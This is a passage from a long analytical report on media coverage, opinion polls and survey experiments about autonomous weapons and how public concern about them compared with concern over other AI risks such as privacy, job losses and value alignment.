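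Articles about killer robots were concentrated in 2017 and 2018, the years of the film and the Google protest, and became scarcer in 2019. The Pentagon and Project Maven were among the institutions that articles about robots mentioned most, which is some evidence that those two events drove the coverage. But articles about job automation, driverless cars and sex robots followed the same pattern, so journalists may just have been more interested in robots of every kind.

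These dates are compatible with the 2015 peak that Imbrie and colleagues found, because Crépel and Cardon counted articles while Imbrie and colleagues calculated weapons stories as a share of all AI news. There was much less AI news in 2015, so weapons stories could have made up a larger share of it that year even if there were more of them two years later.

### Coverage of AI ethics

In articles specifically about AI ethics, bias and privacy came up much more often than weapons. For *AI in the headlines*, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) searched for English-language articles in which a term for AI appeared within two words of a term such as "ethics" or "moral". After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they read the remaining 254 articles, which dated from 2014 to October 2018, with more than half from 2018. They recorded every ethical issue in each article and, separately, every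 type of AI.

Prejudice came up in 57 articles, privacy in 55 and job losses in 39. Weaponisation was the seventh most common issue, with 29. But among specific technologies, autonomous weapons came second, with 30 articles to autonomous vehicles' 53. Prejudice can arise in many kinds of software, from hiring tools to cameras, so it can be the most common issue without any one technology ranking high. Weapons were a vivid example for journalists writing about AI ethics, even in articles mainly about something else.

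Chuan and colleagues found that the proportion of AI articles touching on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. The Google protest and the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, both happened in 2018, and the study's categories cannot separate their effects. It had no category for weapons, so a coder would have had to file a story about Maven under ethics, misuse, threats or politics. The risks recorded most often were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and privacy.

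By the end of the decade, weapons were not a prominent topic in news coverage of AI ethics. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Daria Mehra of the analytics company Quid sorted 3,661 articles on AI ethics, published over about a year, into seven topics. The largest was ethical frameworks and guidelines, at 32%, followed by data privacy, facial recognition and biased algorithms. None of the seven was about weapons, though some weapons stories may have been included under "ethics in robotics and driverless cars". In a similar analysis of 2020 news coverage in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the leading themes were guidelines, research and education, and facial recognition.

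### How the ranking depends on the measure

The killer robots topic in Crépel and Cardon's study contained about 230 articles, which was 11% of the critical articles but only 0.8% of all the articles they collected. Both figures are correct, but the first suggests that weapons were a major worry and the second that the press hardly noticed them. The dangers rank in the same order on either measure, because the shares for web algorithms and job losses shrink by the same factor.

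The order does change with the period, the outlet and what the researchers counted:

| Study | Measure | Place of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Imbrie and colleagues | Total uses of each frame, 2012–2020 | Fourth of four frames |
| Imbrie and colleagues | Share of AI articles at the 2015 peak | Second of four frames |
| Imbrie and colleagues | Uses in the *New York Times*, 2012–2020 | First of four frames |
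| Crépel and Cardon | Share of critical articles, 2015–2019 | Fourth of 23 topics |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | Issues in articles on AI ethics | Seventh |
| Ouchchy and colleagues | Specific technologies in the same articles | Second |

The first three rows come from a single set of articles. In the *New York Times*, the killer robots frame appeared 121 times, against 105 for competition and 79 for job losses, so someone who followed AI through the paper could reasonably have thought of weapons as its leading danger. The frame also led in *Slate*, *The Christian Science Monitor* and *CQ Roll Call*, which covers Congress. On the investment site Seeking Alpha, it appeared only twice, while job losses appeared 107 times.

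The *New York Times* figures are the most favourable evidence for the claim that weapons were *the* public face of AI danger. But they come from the same loose search terms as the 2015 peak, and the comparison leaves out bias and privacy. Crépel and Cardon's comparison includes many more dangers, and weapons rank behind both job losses and fears about AI's future.

### The Terminator in print

Imbrie and colleagues left "terminator" out of their search terms because it brought in too many irrelevant articles. The word still appeared in 71 of the articles with the killer robots frame, or about 15%, so references to the films were common in weapons coverage, though most of the articles had none.

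This is a count of words, and none of these researchers counted pictures, so their work does not show how often news stories used film stills like those in the 2014 Geneva coverage.

News coverage had also long linked AI to science fiction. Fast and Horvitz found that in the *New York Times* this link was strongest in the early 1990s, two decades before the campaign. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, lists "runaway science" as one of the two most common frames in AI news. This frame, also called "Frankenstein's monster" in the study, is about inventions escaping their makers, whether or not a weapon is involved.

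Crépel and Cardon found that articles about killer robots and articles about AI's future shared much of their vocabulary. Verbs such as "destroy", "enslave" and "surpass" were typical of these articles, and the victim was usually humanity as a whole. Articles about algorithms named particular victims, such as women or black patients. Readers could therefore have seen weapons that obey orders and machines that rebel described in much the same language, although shared vocabulary does not prove that journalists confused the two.

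### What counts of articles leave out

Counting articles gives the same weight to a front-page investigation and a passing mention in a trade newsletter. It also misses most of the audience for *Slaughterbots*, which spread through social media, and it doesn't show what readers thought. Fast and Horvitz checked one trend outside the press and found that talk of losing control of AI also grew on Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

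Nearly all the detailed evidence is American or British, and weapons may have been more or less prominent in news coverage elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news from several countries and finds that coverage of every category of AI risk except privacy and security varied significantly between them.

Newer retrospective studies do little to settle the ranking. *Media's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 166 articles in three American newspapers from 2014 to 2023, identifies privacy and surveillance as the main ethical concerns. But such a small sample over ten years could easily miss a short burst of interest in weapons.

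These counts also can't establish whether weapons stories displaced stories about misalignment. If they had, coverage of AI's future might have dipped in 2017 and 2018, when killer robots were most in the news, but Crépel and Cardon found that it stayed fairly steady across the five years. This is mild evidence against displacement, but nobody knows what editors would have published without the campaign, film or protests. Coverage of AI's future might have grown, or it might have shrunk because journalists had less reason to write about dangerous machines.

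## What opinion surveys found

Most people disapproved of autonomous weapons when pollsters described them. There is much less evidence that weapons were what people had in mind when they thought about the dangers of AI. In the most detailed American survey of the period, respondents rated weapons about as important as other AI problems but the least likely to affect many people in the United States.

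Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that survey, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. It was a good time to test whether publicity about military AI could push weapons to the top of people's worries, because the survey began five days after Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract.

### Thirteen AI problems in June 2018

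Each respondent read short descriptions of five problems chosen at random from a list of 13, so only about 750 people rated each problem. They estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, first in the United States and then around the world. They also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage the problem carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

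The table gives the averages for six of the 13 problems, from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. "Value alignment" was the survey's term for keeping AI systems safe and in line with human values, so it is the closest item to misalignment.

| Problem | Likelihood, US | Importance | Likelihood × importance, US | Likelihood, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 | 1.77 | 71% |
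| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 | 1.75 | 69% |
| Job losses | 62% | 2.50 | 1.56 | 65% |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 | 1.54 | 64% |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 2.58 | 1.42 | 62% |
| Critical AI failure | 55% | 2.47 | 1.36 | 58% |

Weapons ranked third in importance, behind data privacy and cyber attacks. Multiplying likelihood by importance gives a rough measure of overall priority, on which weapons ranked only eleventh, at about 1.42 (0.55 × 2.58). Surveillance ranked first, at about 1.77 (0.69 × 2.56). Weapons and surveillance were almost equal in importance, so nearly all of the difference came from likelihood.

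Multiplying importance by likelihood may rank weapons too low. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had already considered likelihood when they rated importance. Their evidence was that critical AI failure, described as accidents that could kill a tenth or more of humanity, received the lowest importance rating of the 13 items. It ranked below value alignment, whose description mentioned only physical harm to people. Respondents can hardly have thought that hundreds of millions of deaths would matter less, so they probably gave the item a lower rating because they thought it improbable. If they did the same with weapons, multiplying by likelihood counts their doubts twice.

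The ranking by importance is not reliable either, since all 13 averages fell between 2.47 and 2.62. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard error of 0.02 or 0.03 points for each average, which measures how far the average might be off because of who happened to be in the sample. Chance could easily produce the 0.06-point gap between weapons, in third place, and the problem in tenth. The survey is therefore not good evidence that Americans considered weapons either more or less important than value alignment.

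The gaps in likelihood were larger, but they depended on whether respondents considered the United States or the whole world. Their average estimate for weapons was 7.6 percentage points higher for the world, more than twice the increase for any other problem. That moved weapons from eleventh to seventh on the combined measure. Americans may have expected armies to use these weapons mainly in wars abroad, though nobody asked them for their reasons.

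### What respondents read about each problem

Few respondents can have known much about all 13 problems, so the descriptions mattered. On weapons, respondents read that military robots could reduce the need for human fighters, but that some people feared mass violence because armies and terrorists could get such weapons cheaply and in bulk. That fear was close to the argument of *Slaughterbots*, which FLI had released seven months earlier. Respondents were also asked how important a ban was, so someone who feared the weapons but thought a ban would fail might have given the item a low rating.

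For value alignment, respondents read that AI systems could unintentionally make decisions that went against their users' values. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang said it was somewhat surprising that people rated such an abstract concept so highly, and she thought many had probably not heard the term before. Their answers therefore show that the worry made sense to people once it was explained, but not that they already had it. The same applies to weapons, though news coverage and films had made those more familiar.

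The items also overlapped. The description of critical AI failure included military uses of AI as well as power grids and hospitals. Another item, on an arms race between the United States and China, included autonomous weapons and the risk that the two countries would deploy military systems they could not fully control. A respondent who feared that armed machines would get out of control could have expressed this under any of three items, so the survey cannot cleanly separate concern about weapons from concern about AI that behaves in unintended ways.

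The four problems that ranked highest were surveillance, data privacy, online manipulation and cyber attacks. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering all four widely at the time, and Zhang mentioned stories about hacking and manipulation on Facebook. Autonomous weapons had also been in the news, but many reports on the Google protest did not mention them. Without an earlier survey using the same questions, nobody can tell whether the protest or the film had raised concern about weapons.

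### AI among other global risks

Before reading about any of these problems, each respondent had considered five of 15 possible global risks that could each seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents gave "harmful consequences of AI" a 45% chance of happening within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. They rated its probable impact at 2.29 on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), and only the failure to address climate change scored lower. For weapons of mass destruction, the figures were 49% and 3.04.

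These percentages are unrealistic as forecasts, since taken literally they would mean that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people may have favoured the middle of the scale. The ranking of the disasters by likelihood is more informative, and AI was near the bottom.

Yet 12% of the same respondents expected "high-level machine intelligence" to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. Zhang and Dafoe defined the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. About another fifth expected it to be bad on balance, and 5% expected it to be extremely good.

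The two results are compatible if people expected the worst harm to come later. The question about global risks covered only ten years, while the question about machine intelligence concerned the long run. The typical respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028 but may have expected a catastrophe to take longer. The wording may also have contributed to the difference, since the answer that 12% chose mentioned possible extinction, so they did not have to think of it themselves.

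Killer robots were unusually prominent in critical news about AI that year. About one American in eight still chose the most pessimistic answer about advanced AI, though the share might have been higher or lower without the publicity.

### The campaign's polls

The best-known figures on autonomous weapons come from polls by Ipsos, a market research company, in 2018 and 2020–21. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the polls, and Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, publicised the results. The figures below come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), except for the number of countries in the first poll, which comes from Amnesty International USA.

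| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 – January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The second and third polls used the same question, which Human Rights Watch (2021) published. Respondents were told that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems. These weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones, whose targets humans select. Respondents were then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

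The question is fairly neutral for a poll paid for by campaigners. It avoids the phrase "killer robots" and explains how the weapons differ from drones, which many people would otherwise have missed. But it mentions a UN review and moral implications, which suggests that something may be wrong with the weapons, and it gives no reason why an army might want them, such as protecting its own soldiers.

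Opinion varied widely between countries. In 2018 opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78%, followed by South Korea and Hungary at 74%. Support was strongest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%. By the third poll, majorities opposed the weapons in 26 of the 28 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots emphasised that the 26 included five of the countries most active in developing such weapons: Russia (58%), the United Kingdom (56%), the United States (55%), China (53%) and Israel (53%).

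*Slaughterbots* and the Google protest both came between the first two polls, when opposition rose by five points. The second poll added three countries, but this probably does not explain the rise. If Ipsos kept all 23 original countries and counted each equally, the new ones would have needed more than 90% opposition to cause the rise alone. Small differences in wording or sampling could account for some of it, as could many other events in those two years. Opposition then stayed level until 2021, so if the film and the protest changed people's minds, the effect neither grew nor faded.

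The opponents' reasons matched the campaign's arguments. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 66% of them agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% objected that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% were concerned about technical failures. Technical failure is the closest of these concerns to misalignment, but it also includes broken sensors and jammed signals.

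The campaign used such polls to press governments. In October 2019 it had YouGov ask people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) pointed out that all ten governments agreed that human control over force was important, but none was working for a new treaty. A poll can show a minister that a ban would be popular, but not whether voters would remember the issue at an election.

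### What AI researchers thought

AI researchers objected more strongly than the public, and they distinguished sharply between kinds of military work. In September and October 2019, Zhang and Anderljung's team surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. The team asked each respondent whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on two of three kinds of military project.

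| Military work | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

In the survey, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up work on autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Respondents give up nothing by saying so. Only about a dozen Google employees had resigned over Project Maven by mid-May 2018, though the comparison is loose because Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

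The researchers also approved of Google's withdrawal from Maven, by 59% to 9%. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but not the Pentagon's case for the project, which may have raised approval somewhat.

The American public trusted the US military much more than AI researchers did. In June 2018, 49% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI in the public interest, about the same as for university researchers and more than the 39% for Google. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public's average trust in the military was 1.56, compared with 0.73 among researchers working in the United States. The Google protest reflected a common view among AI researchers, but many Americans would have trusted the Pentagon with the technology more than Google, which was leaving Project Maven.

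The researchers disapproved strongly of autonomous weapons but did not rate them as the most important AI problem. Among 13 problems rated for importance, a treaty against the misuse of autonomous weapons averaged 2.47, tied with online manipulation for sixth place. Bias in criminal justice, the safety of driverless cars and critical AI failures all scored slightly higher. The description of critical failure given to researchers was milder than the one given to the public, and its examples were a regional power cut and a market crash. Value alignment scored 2.35, but only about 160 people rated each problem, so the difference between its score and that of weapons could be due to chance.

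In the same survey, 68% wanted more priority for AI safety research, which Zhang and colleagues defined broadly to include making systems reliable as well as making them follow their operators' intentions. A similar survey in 2016 found 47%, but it used a narrower definition. Researchers overwhelmingly opposed autonomous weapons and also widely supported safety work. This suggests that they could care about both, though it does not show that either concern led to the other.

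### Nine countries in 2026

In January 2026, when armies were using AI in several wars, Ipsos began surveying 9,000 people for Jungherr and colleagues. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 as the midpoint. The table shows the average ratings in the United Kingdom and Taiwan, the countries least and most favourable to an autonomous weapon, and in the United States.

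| Military use of AI | United Kingdom | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
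| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

Autonomous killing scored lowest of the military uses of AI in every country, usually by a clear margin, but it fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. In most of the countries, people on average leaned slightly towards accepting it.

US respondents gave their highest rating to image analysis, the use most like Maven's original task, and rated even picking targets for air strikes well above the midpoint. The employees who had refused to help with any "warfare technology" were objecting to uses that most people in 2026 seemed willing to accept, at least from an army. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask whether a company like Google should supply the technology.

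The results are very different from those of the Ipsos poll five years earlier, in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine may have changed some minds, but the question was also different. The 2026 version described a "defense system" destroying enemy units on a battlefield, which many people who would object to a drone hunting individuals could accept. In their 2015 open letter, the researchers had likewise asked for a ban only on offensive weapons.

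Other answers from the same Americans suggest that wording explains a good deal, though only an experiment could show how much. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement was 5.15 that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable and 6.05 that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A person could agree with both statements and still approve of a machine that defends soldiers.

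Jungherr and colleagues also tested whether moral objection to autonomous weapons spread to military AI in general, and found that it hardly did. People who were one standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference between respondents) more opposed in principle rated the six uses only 0.02 points lower on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. They rated the autonomous weapon alone 0.17 points lower. Seeing AI as beneficial to society mattered far more, adding 0.63 points to the average for all six uses, and people who were readier to use military force were also more favourable. The campaign's moral argument evidently appealed to many people, but they applied it mainly to autonomous weapons.

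Respondents also rated four statements about the general risks of AI, covering lost jobs, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. In seven of the nine countries, they agreed most strongly, on average, that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats. In the United States, average agreement with that statement was 5.59 out of 7, against 5.23 for job losses. People can more easily agree that something "could" happen than that it is likely, and the statement did not specify whether the threat would come from misalignment, weapons or something else. Even so, people were still willing to believe in larger dangers from AI after years of publicity about killer robots.

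### Whether people had weapons in mind

All these questions described autonomous weapons before asking for an opinion, so the answers measure disapproval. How much people think about these weapons without being prompted has to be judged from more indirect evidence.

In another part of the 2018 American survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked roughly a quarter of their respondents which of ten technologies used "artificial intelligence", without defining the term. Of these respondents, 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless vehicles and 54% drones that need no human controller. Most therefore connected AI with self-directed drones, but slightly more connected it with virtual assistants. Zhang and Dafoe did not describe the drones as armed, and some inattentive respondents ticked too few boxes, so the results are only a rough indication of what AI brought to mind.

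Respondents to the 2026 survey could answer that they were unable to assess a use. About 12% rated none of the six uses, mostly for that reason. The share who said they could not assess any of them ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Jungherr and colleagues concluded that these people had not yet formed strong views on military AI, although the subject had been in the news for more than a decade.

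People who objected to autonomous weapons on principle were more likely than others to leave all six uses unrated, so the average ratings probably slightly overstate how favourably the public viewed military AI.

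## Experiments on the "killer robots" label and on what moves opinion

Critics accused the campaign of using the name "killer robots" to frighten people. If they were right, the disapproval in polls would be a reaction more to the name than to the weapons.

### The name and the films

Carpenter tested this in 2013, the year the campaign launched, and described the result on Duck of Minerva. The polling firm YouGov told 1,000 Americans that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". It then asked them two questions, using neutral terms for a random half and "robot" terms for the others. Millar and Moon reproduce the wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

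| Question | Neutral half | "Robot" half |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about using these in war | "completely autonomous robotic weapons" | "completely autonomous lethal robots" |
| Support for the campaign, described as | An unnamed campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" | The "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" |

The two halves gave almost the same answers, with differences within the margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons and supported the campaign, whichever wording they read. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". She also checked whether the name made people take the issue less seriously, and found that it did not.

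It was a mild test. The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign, so Carpenter did not measure whether it changes feelings about the weapons. Millar and Moon add that "killer" is easy to miss inside an organisation's name, and that "lethal" can be a neutral word, as in "lethal dose". Everyone had also just read about machines that decide when to fire, which is alarming whatever the machines are called. With 500 people in each half, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But if the name accounted for most of the opposition, the gap would have been much larger.

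*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Carpenter, who also summarised it for Good Authority, tested whether films affect opinion on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, as a reminder of the films, and half answered it afterwards. The reminder made no significant difference across the whole sample. The "killer robots" label made no significant difference either, even after Young and Carpenter controlled for other influences on people's views. They call the 2013 result an earlier exploratory analysis, so the two publications may use the same survey and should not count as two independent tests of the label.

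People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. The first finding is a correlation, so something else about these people, such as an interest in technology, could explain it. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled who received it, though a result confined to a small group can more easily be due to chance.

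In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, Scharre wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Young and Carpenter could not test that, because they compared Americans who had just been reminded of such films with Americans who had also grown up with them. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, but people do not always know where their fears come from.

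### Usefulness and rivals

In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment on how this opposition changes when people hear reasons to want the weapons. He asked one group of Americans whether the United States should develop them, a question much like Carpenter's, without giving any reasons. In this group, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

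Other groups answered the same question with a scenario attached. The scenarios varied in whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or carry out attacks, and in whether they would be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose significantly when the scenario made the weapons look more necessary.

Millar and Moon object that people's answers to a scenario may reflect what they think of the weapon's purpose instead of the weapon. Someone who has no idea what "phased cyclotrons" are may still say the government should develop them to guard against terrorism. Horowitz's design partly avoids this problem. If two groups hear about the same purpose, and only one hears that the weapons work better than the alternatives, the purpose cannot explain a difference between their answers. The objection is stronger when he compares answers to a scenario with answers to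 the question asked without one.

Opposition also depended on what other countries were doing. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told a university audience that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. A survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found a similar effect. In August 2018, two months after Google announced its withdrawal from Maven, 30% of adult internet users supported developing AI for warfare and 39% did not. When asked to assume that adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. The 15-point rise in support is large, though AI for warfare includes much more than autonomous weapons.

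*AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint based on 2,500 Americans, reports that respondents became more favourable to autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals or allies were developing them, but that foreign competition did not affect their support for global cooperation to limit AI in war. Someone can want their own country to keep up in an arms race and still prefer that every country stop. AI researchers made roughly this case for a treaty in 2015.

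### Carpenter and Horowitz on how to ask

Carpenter accepted most of Horowitz's data but disputed his conclusions. Horowitz had written that it was too early to say that public opposition meant the weapons breached the Martens Clause, the provision on "public conscience" that the campaign relied on. In her reply on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter argued that researchers can get almost any answer by asking leading questions. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if someone had described the weapons turning on their masters or slaughtering civilians.

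She also thought his scenarios were one-sided. They mentioned soldiers' lives and military effectiveness, but not dead civilians, malfunctions or a greater likelihood of war, all of which her own respondents had raised. She argued that conscience is about what people think is right, even when something else would be useful. In surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, Americans were told to assume that torture would work. Some changed their minds, but most still opposed it.

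Carpenter preferred to ask a bare question and then invite people to explain their answers. In her 2013 survey, most supporters of the weapons wrote about protecting American forces, and hardly any wrote about sparing civilians. Opponents mostly gave moral reasons, along with some practical fears. She reported in Good Authority that members of the military and veterans opposed the weapons even more than civilians did, although a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them.

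Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that he wanted to know whether context changes opinions and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answer to a bare question may be what political scientists call a "non-attitude", a reply with no settled opinion behind it. Once the issue becomes prominent, politicians and campaigners will give people reasons, and giving survey respondents a scenario imitates that. Answers to a bare question also don't show whether people object to autonomy or to weapons of any kind. He doubted that open questions would solve this, because people often find it hard to put moral reactions into words.

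As for bias, Horowitz pointed out that some groups had heard that the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out scenarios in which the weapons were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed these weapons, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition.

In a comment below Horowitz's post, Carpenter complained that his survey experiment had asked people "to turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions". She said she did not object to survey experiments in general.

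Carpenter's method is better for testing whether the campaign invented public disapproval, because it records what people say before anyone argues with them. Horowitz's results support her, since more people opposed the weapons than favoured them when he asked without giving any arguments. But a government that wants autonomous weapons will talk about soldiers' lives and foreign rivals, and his experiment gives a better idea of how opinion would hold up. It shows only half of such a debate, because the other side would talk about dead civilians. Carpenter's comparison with torture is only partly reassuring for the campaign. Americans had argued about torture for years, while few had thought much about autonomous weapons, so their views on the weapons were probably easier to change.

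She also wrote that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed after hearing the favourable information. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 48% who opposed the weapons, strongly or otherwise, without hearing it.

### Mistakes, blame and dignity

A later experiment included the danger to civilians that Carpenter had found missing. For *Algorithmic Aversion?* (*Security Studies*, 2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recruited 999 Americans online in June 2022. The participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village. They said whether they would prefer to send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose software does. Both drones are armed, so a general dislike of weapons cannot explain the choice, as it might explain answers to a question without this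 comparison.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. The table covers the four that differed only in what they heard about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one.

| What participants heard about the risk | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Share choosing it |
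|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times | About 66% |

The last three shares are approximate because they are calculated from the 7% and the odds ratios. The rise from 7% to 13% is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the risk figures. The rise from 13% to 61% is far too large to be due to chance, but the last step could easily be. About a third of the participants still preferred a human pilot who was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake.

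The 7% is much lower than the 38% who supported the weapons in Horowitz's experiment, but the questions were different. His respondents could approve of autonomous weapons without giving up anything else, while these participants had to choose between two drones, even if they first answered "neither".

Most people seem to assume that the autonomous drone will make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans who were given the basic scenario estimated the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the pilot, so fear of mistakes doesn't fully explain the preference.

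Accountability mattered less to respondents than the campaign's arguments would suggest. The fifth group was told that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, but was not significantly more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people told only that the risks were equal (odds ratio 1.2, p = 0.48). In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Only 8 of 216 people in the group without risk information mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. The "accountability gap" makes sense to people once someone points it out, but few seem to think of it themselves. The single sentence about accountable officers may also have failed to reassure anyone.

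The evidence on dignity is correlational, because the researchers could not randomly assign people's moral views. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants rated their agreement that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged an imaginary machine for executing prisoners. Those most concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this relationship was not significant among those told that the piloted drone was riskier for civilians.

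Rosert and Sauer had advised campaigners to put human dignity first. But in the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between deaths by the two drones, although 41% considered killing by the computer program less ethical. These results suggest that many people object morally to killing by machine, but that "dignity" may be the wrong word for their objection. *Algorithmic Aversion?* recommends combining the moral argument with the argument about mistakes, because better technology could invalidate the second.

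The experiment probably exaggerates how easily opinion would shift in practice. Participants were told that data from earlier operations had established the risks. In a real dispute, an army would publish such figures, campaigners would contest them, and the public would have to decide whom to believe.

The result also holds outside the United States and for strikes on enemies other than terrorists. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more favourable to the weapons overall.

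### Moral objections that can change

People who opposed the weapons in Carpenter's research gave moral reasons, yet Horowitz and later researchers changed many people's answers with a sentence or two. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) offers an explanation. It classifies people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction, and by whether they care about the nature of the weapon or its results. An earlier draft (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) named four types of reaction: moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology scepticism.

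Suppose two people feel strongly that autonomous weapons are wrong. One thinks a machine should never kill a person, and the other thinks these weapons will kill too many civilians. Proof that they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do should change the second person's mind but not the first's, though both objections are moral.

Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of a large American election study and found that moral conviction was common and that opponents had differing reasons. They also found that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This fits the drone experiment, in which most people switched when the machine was safer for civilians but a substantial minority did not. Some of that minority may have objected on principle, while others may not have believed the figures.

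It also means that a poll in which 61% oppose autonomous weapons combines people who would never accept them with people who would accept them if they worked better. The second group's support for the campaign depends on how the weapons perform.

### The missing experiment on *Slaughterbots*

No published experiment appears to have shown people *Slaughterbots* and measured their opinions afterwards. When Scharre praised the film as propaganda on the CNAS website, he cited counts of views and news stories but no measure of opinion. No one appears to have tested whether messages about weapons change concern about misalignment, either.

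The closest video study is *I saw it on YouTube*, in which 160 people responded to popular clips of Boston Dynamics robots and a robot vacuum cleaner. Seeing the advanced robots significantly changed their attitudes towards future AI. Short videos can therefore affect how people think about AI in general, at least briefly, but the clips showed real machines and the study was not about weapons. The psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors instead showed some participants a full-length fiction film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film, and took measurements at two points in time. The robot film gave people a clearer understanding of humanoid robots.

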